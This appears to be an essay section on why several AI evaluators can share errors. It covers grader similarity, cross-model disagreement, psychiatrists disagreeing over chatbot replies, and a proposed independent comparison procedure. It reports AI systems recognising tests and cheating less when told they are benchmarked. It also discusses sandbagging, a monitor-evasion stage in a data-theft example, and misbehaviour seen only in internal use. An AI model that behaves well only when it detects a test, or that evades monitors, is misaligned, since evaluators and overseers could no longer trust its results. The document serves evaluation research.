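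Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how closely a grader's marks follow its similarity to the system it is marking. Their measure builds on this formula:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the simplest version of κ, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

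In one study, nine AI models marked the answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions without an answer key. A grader's marks correlated with its similarity to the model it was marking, at 0.84 on average. This is partly because more accurate models tend to resemble good graders, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One grader from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had a key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes.

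A calculation shows why this matters for interpreting disagreement. Suppose three graders give pass-or-fail verdicts, and each is wrong 10% of the time. In the last column, half of each grader's errors are on cases all three get wrong.

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 73% | 86% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |
| Majority verdicts that are wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |

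When graders share errors, they agree more often, but their unanimous verdicts are about 40 times as likely to be wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the higher rate of agreement as a sign of quality.

### Dissent as a warning

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

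But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. So in about nine tenths of the cases where the vote failed, at least one model had dissented correctly. Voting discarded this dissent. An evaluator could have used it to decide which answers a lawyer should check, although some of it would have been mistaken.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used disagreement in this way. A common check for unreliable answers is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers vary. That check fails when the model confidently repeats a mistake, so they also compared its answers with those of other models:

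- self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the group's
- epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

If a model always gives the same wrong date, its self-disagreement is 0. If its answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to the group's, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.7, which signals a possible mistake. If every model in the group gives that wrong date, the model's epistemic uncertainty is also 0.

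Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different companies on ten tasks, including answering questions, translation and mathematics. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, disagreement with other models was significantly greater for wrong answers than for right ones. This signal was weaker where the model's own answers varied, and most useful on tasks with a single correct answer. The models compared had to be varied and plausible, with no near-copies, and weighted by credibility, and similar conditions apply to learning from rival catastrophe models.

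The method still can't detect a mistake that the whole group makes. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, prove a general version of this limit. They divide the expected error of a set of models' predictions, under a broad class of scoring rules, into three parts:

expected error = bias + variance + entropy

Variance is the disagreement between the models, and entropy is the average of each model's own uncertainty. An analyst can calculate both from the predictions alone. Bias is the distance between the models' combined prediction and the truth, so calculating it requires outside information. It corresponds to the error that vendors' catastrophe models share, which does not affect the spread between their results.

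### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a house in a catastrophe model, an AI system might behave differently because it is being evaluated. In a British government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese systems had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

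An AI system that recognizes when it is being tested could mislead every evaluator in the same way. Staged tests share many features, such as fictional companies and tempting opportunities to misbehave, even when different people write them. A system that behaves well whenever it detects these features would pass all the tests, and the evaluators would agree that it was safe even if it misbehaved elsewhere. Using different questions, graders and software might not reduce this error at all.

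There is less evidence about whether AI systems act differently when they suspect a test than about whether they suspect one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt systems to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covered one artificial environment.

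cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's own evidence from inside the system. An automated audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier systems. cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

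Awareness of being tested can also make a system look worse, so the direction of its effect is uncertain. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six systems behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved when making comparable decisions in real use. All six succeeded less often in the tests. Telling a system that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The evaluators could therefore all overestimate a risk if a system misunderstood their tests in the same way.

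Evaluators can reduce this shared error by making tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues built simulated research tasks that the systems they tested couldn't reliably tell from real use. But those were older systems. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that systems may recognize tests more often than it believes.

### When experts disagree about the standard

Human experts can avoid some of the errors that automated graders share, but their disagreement may not measure ignorance either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists separately rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. After a 90-minute training session, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected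 differences between the replies. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error.

Disagreement was widest on replies about hallucinations and suicide and narrowest on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap in disagreement between suicide and ADHD replies was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 of a point. The differences between individual raters were much larger. For example, when rating whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, the strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. The most lenient gave 170 replies a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2.

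Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their marks gives a 3, which reflects neither standard. Adding more psychiatrists would not solve this. When the researchers polled over 100 at a conference, the answers were again split almost evenly, according to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*.

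The spread among the three psychiatrists here measures disagreement about what a chatbot ought to do. Better evidence about the replies would hardly reduce it, because all three had read the same words. An evaluator could ask separately whether a reply discloses that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check, and whether it should, which is a professional judgement that a developer or regulator has to make openly.

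Evaluators can agree more when the task is narrower. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and an automated grader rated how chatbots handled simulated conversations about suicide risk. Agreement between the grader and the clinicians ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But in the most common type of disagreement between two clinicians, which made up 27.5% of 229 disagreements, one saw best practice and the other saw a high potential for harm.

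### Missing answers and missing outcomes

Several evaluators can also all miss a problem because none of them tests for it. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it used Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Long tasks with network access were hard to test in 24 hours. Several evaluators working to the same deadline would probably have missed the same behaviour, just as every earthquake model missed the possibility of the Tohoku earthquake.

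Evaluators have some outcomes to check against. They can run a test hundreds of times, or replay an incident with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a hurricane. Developers can also compare tests with ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, much as a catastrophe model can be checked against claims from common storms. Comparing tests with ordinary use can reveal errors in everyday behaviour, but provides little evidence about how often a system would do something catastrophic.

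Even these checks could get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Three evaluators and one harm

Suppose three evaluators estimate how often a system could steal data from a specified company network without being caught. They break the task into stages, each conditional on the one before.

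| Evaluator | Gets into the network | Reaches the data | Escapes detection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest, so at least one evaluator must be wrong by a factor of about 2.4 or more. Someone who had read only A's report would not have known how uncertain the answer was.

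A and C agree on how often the system gets in, and their estimates of how likely it is to reach the data differ by a factor of 1.5. Their estimates of how likely it is to escape detection differ by a factor of four, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap between their overall estimates on a log scale. A may have assumed that a monitor reads the system's reasoning, while C assumed that the monitor sees only the system's actions. In that case they were describing different networks, and the gap would shrink once they agreed on the monitoring. If they assumed the same monitoring, the gap would reflect real uncertainty about whether it works.

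Suppose the system recognised all three tests and held back, which halved its overall success rate each time. Without that effect, the evaluators would have reported 8%, 20% and 48%. The highest figure would still be six times the lowest, so the evaluators could not detect the problem from the ratio. The average would be 25%, higher than any estimate they actually made.

The spread also can't show how likely anyone is to use the system for such an attack, or how much harm the theft would do. An insurer would need both figures to estimate a loss.

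### A comparison modelled on Texas

The Texas fund's practice suggests how to organise a better comparison. The following procedure keeps its most useful features, and corrects its habit of choosing the weights after seeing the results:

1. An organiser independent of the developer specifies one quantity, including the version of the system, the budget, the safeguards and the monitoring. It also chooses the evaluators, so that the developer can't pick ones who are likely to agree.
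2. Every evaluator gets the same access and works alone. Each submits an overall estimate, a range and an estimate for each stage before seeing anyone else's.
3. The evaluators then meet to explain the gaps and may revise their figures. Where possible, they swap one component at a time, such as running A's test with C's monitor.
4. The organiser publishes every estimate from before and after the meeting, including outliers. If it needs a single figure, it uses a rule it announced at the start.

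Publishing the earlier estimates matters because discussion can remove real disagreements as well as mistakes. Outsiders never saw the disagreements that METR and Anthropic settled before publication.

The organiser could also include a system that the organiser knows has a hidden property, such as one trained to underperform whenever it detects a test. If all the evaluators missed the property, they would learn of a shared error that they could not have found by comparing their estimates. The result might not apply to systems that learn to underperform in some other way, but it would be better than having no outcome to check.

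A single percentage suggests more precision than an evaluator has, and some evaluators will object to percentages for this reason, but a verbal rating hides the same uncertainty. Evaluators could give wide ranges, and leave a stage blank if they have no basis for an estimate. It is useful to know which stages nobody can estimate.

Publishing the results could also help attackers or competitors. An organiser could publish the estimates and withhold the methods, much as Aon withheld the vendors' names, but outsiders could not then check the explanation for each gap between estimates.

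A more serious danger is that a developer would advertise close agreement as proof of safety. Regulators could guard against this by requiring extra precautions when evaluators disagree widely, but never allowing fewer because they agree. The comparison could then only add to developers' obligations, which would give them a reason to resist it, so participation would probably have to be compulsory.

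The results would also go out of date quickly. peralice wrote that systems often don't stop cheating when a test is obvious, and Fable 5.2 provided a counterexample four days later. A comparison that took six months might describe a system that few people still used. Evaluators could keep up only by limiting the comparison to a few quantities and repeating it with each major release.
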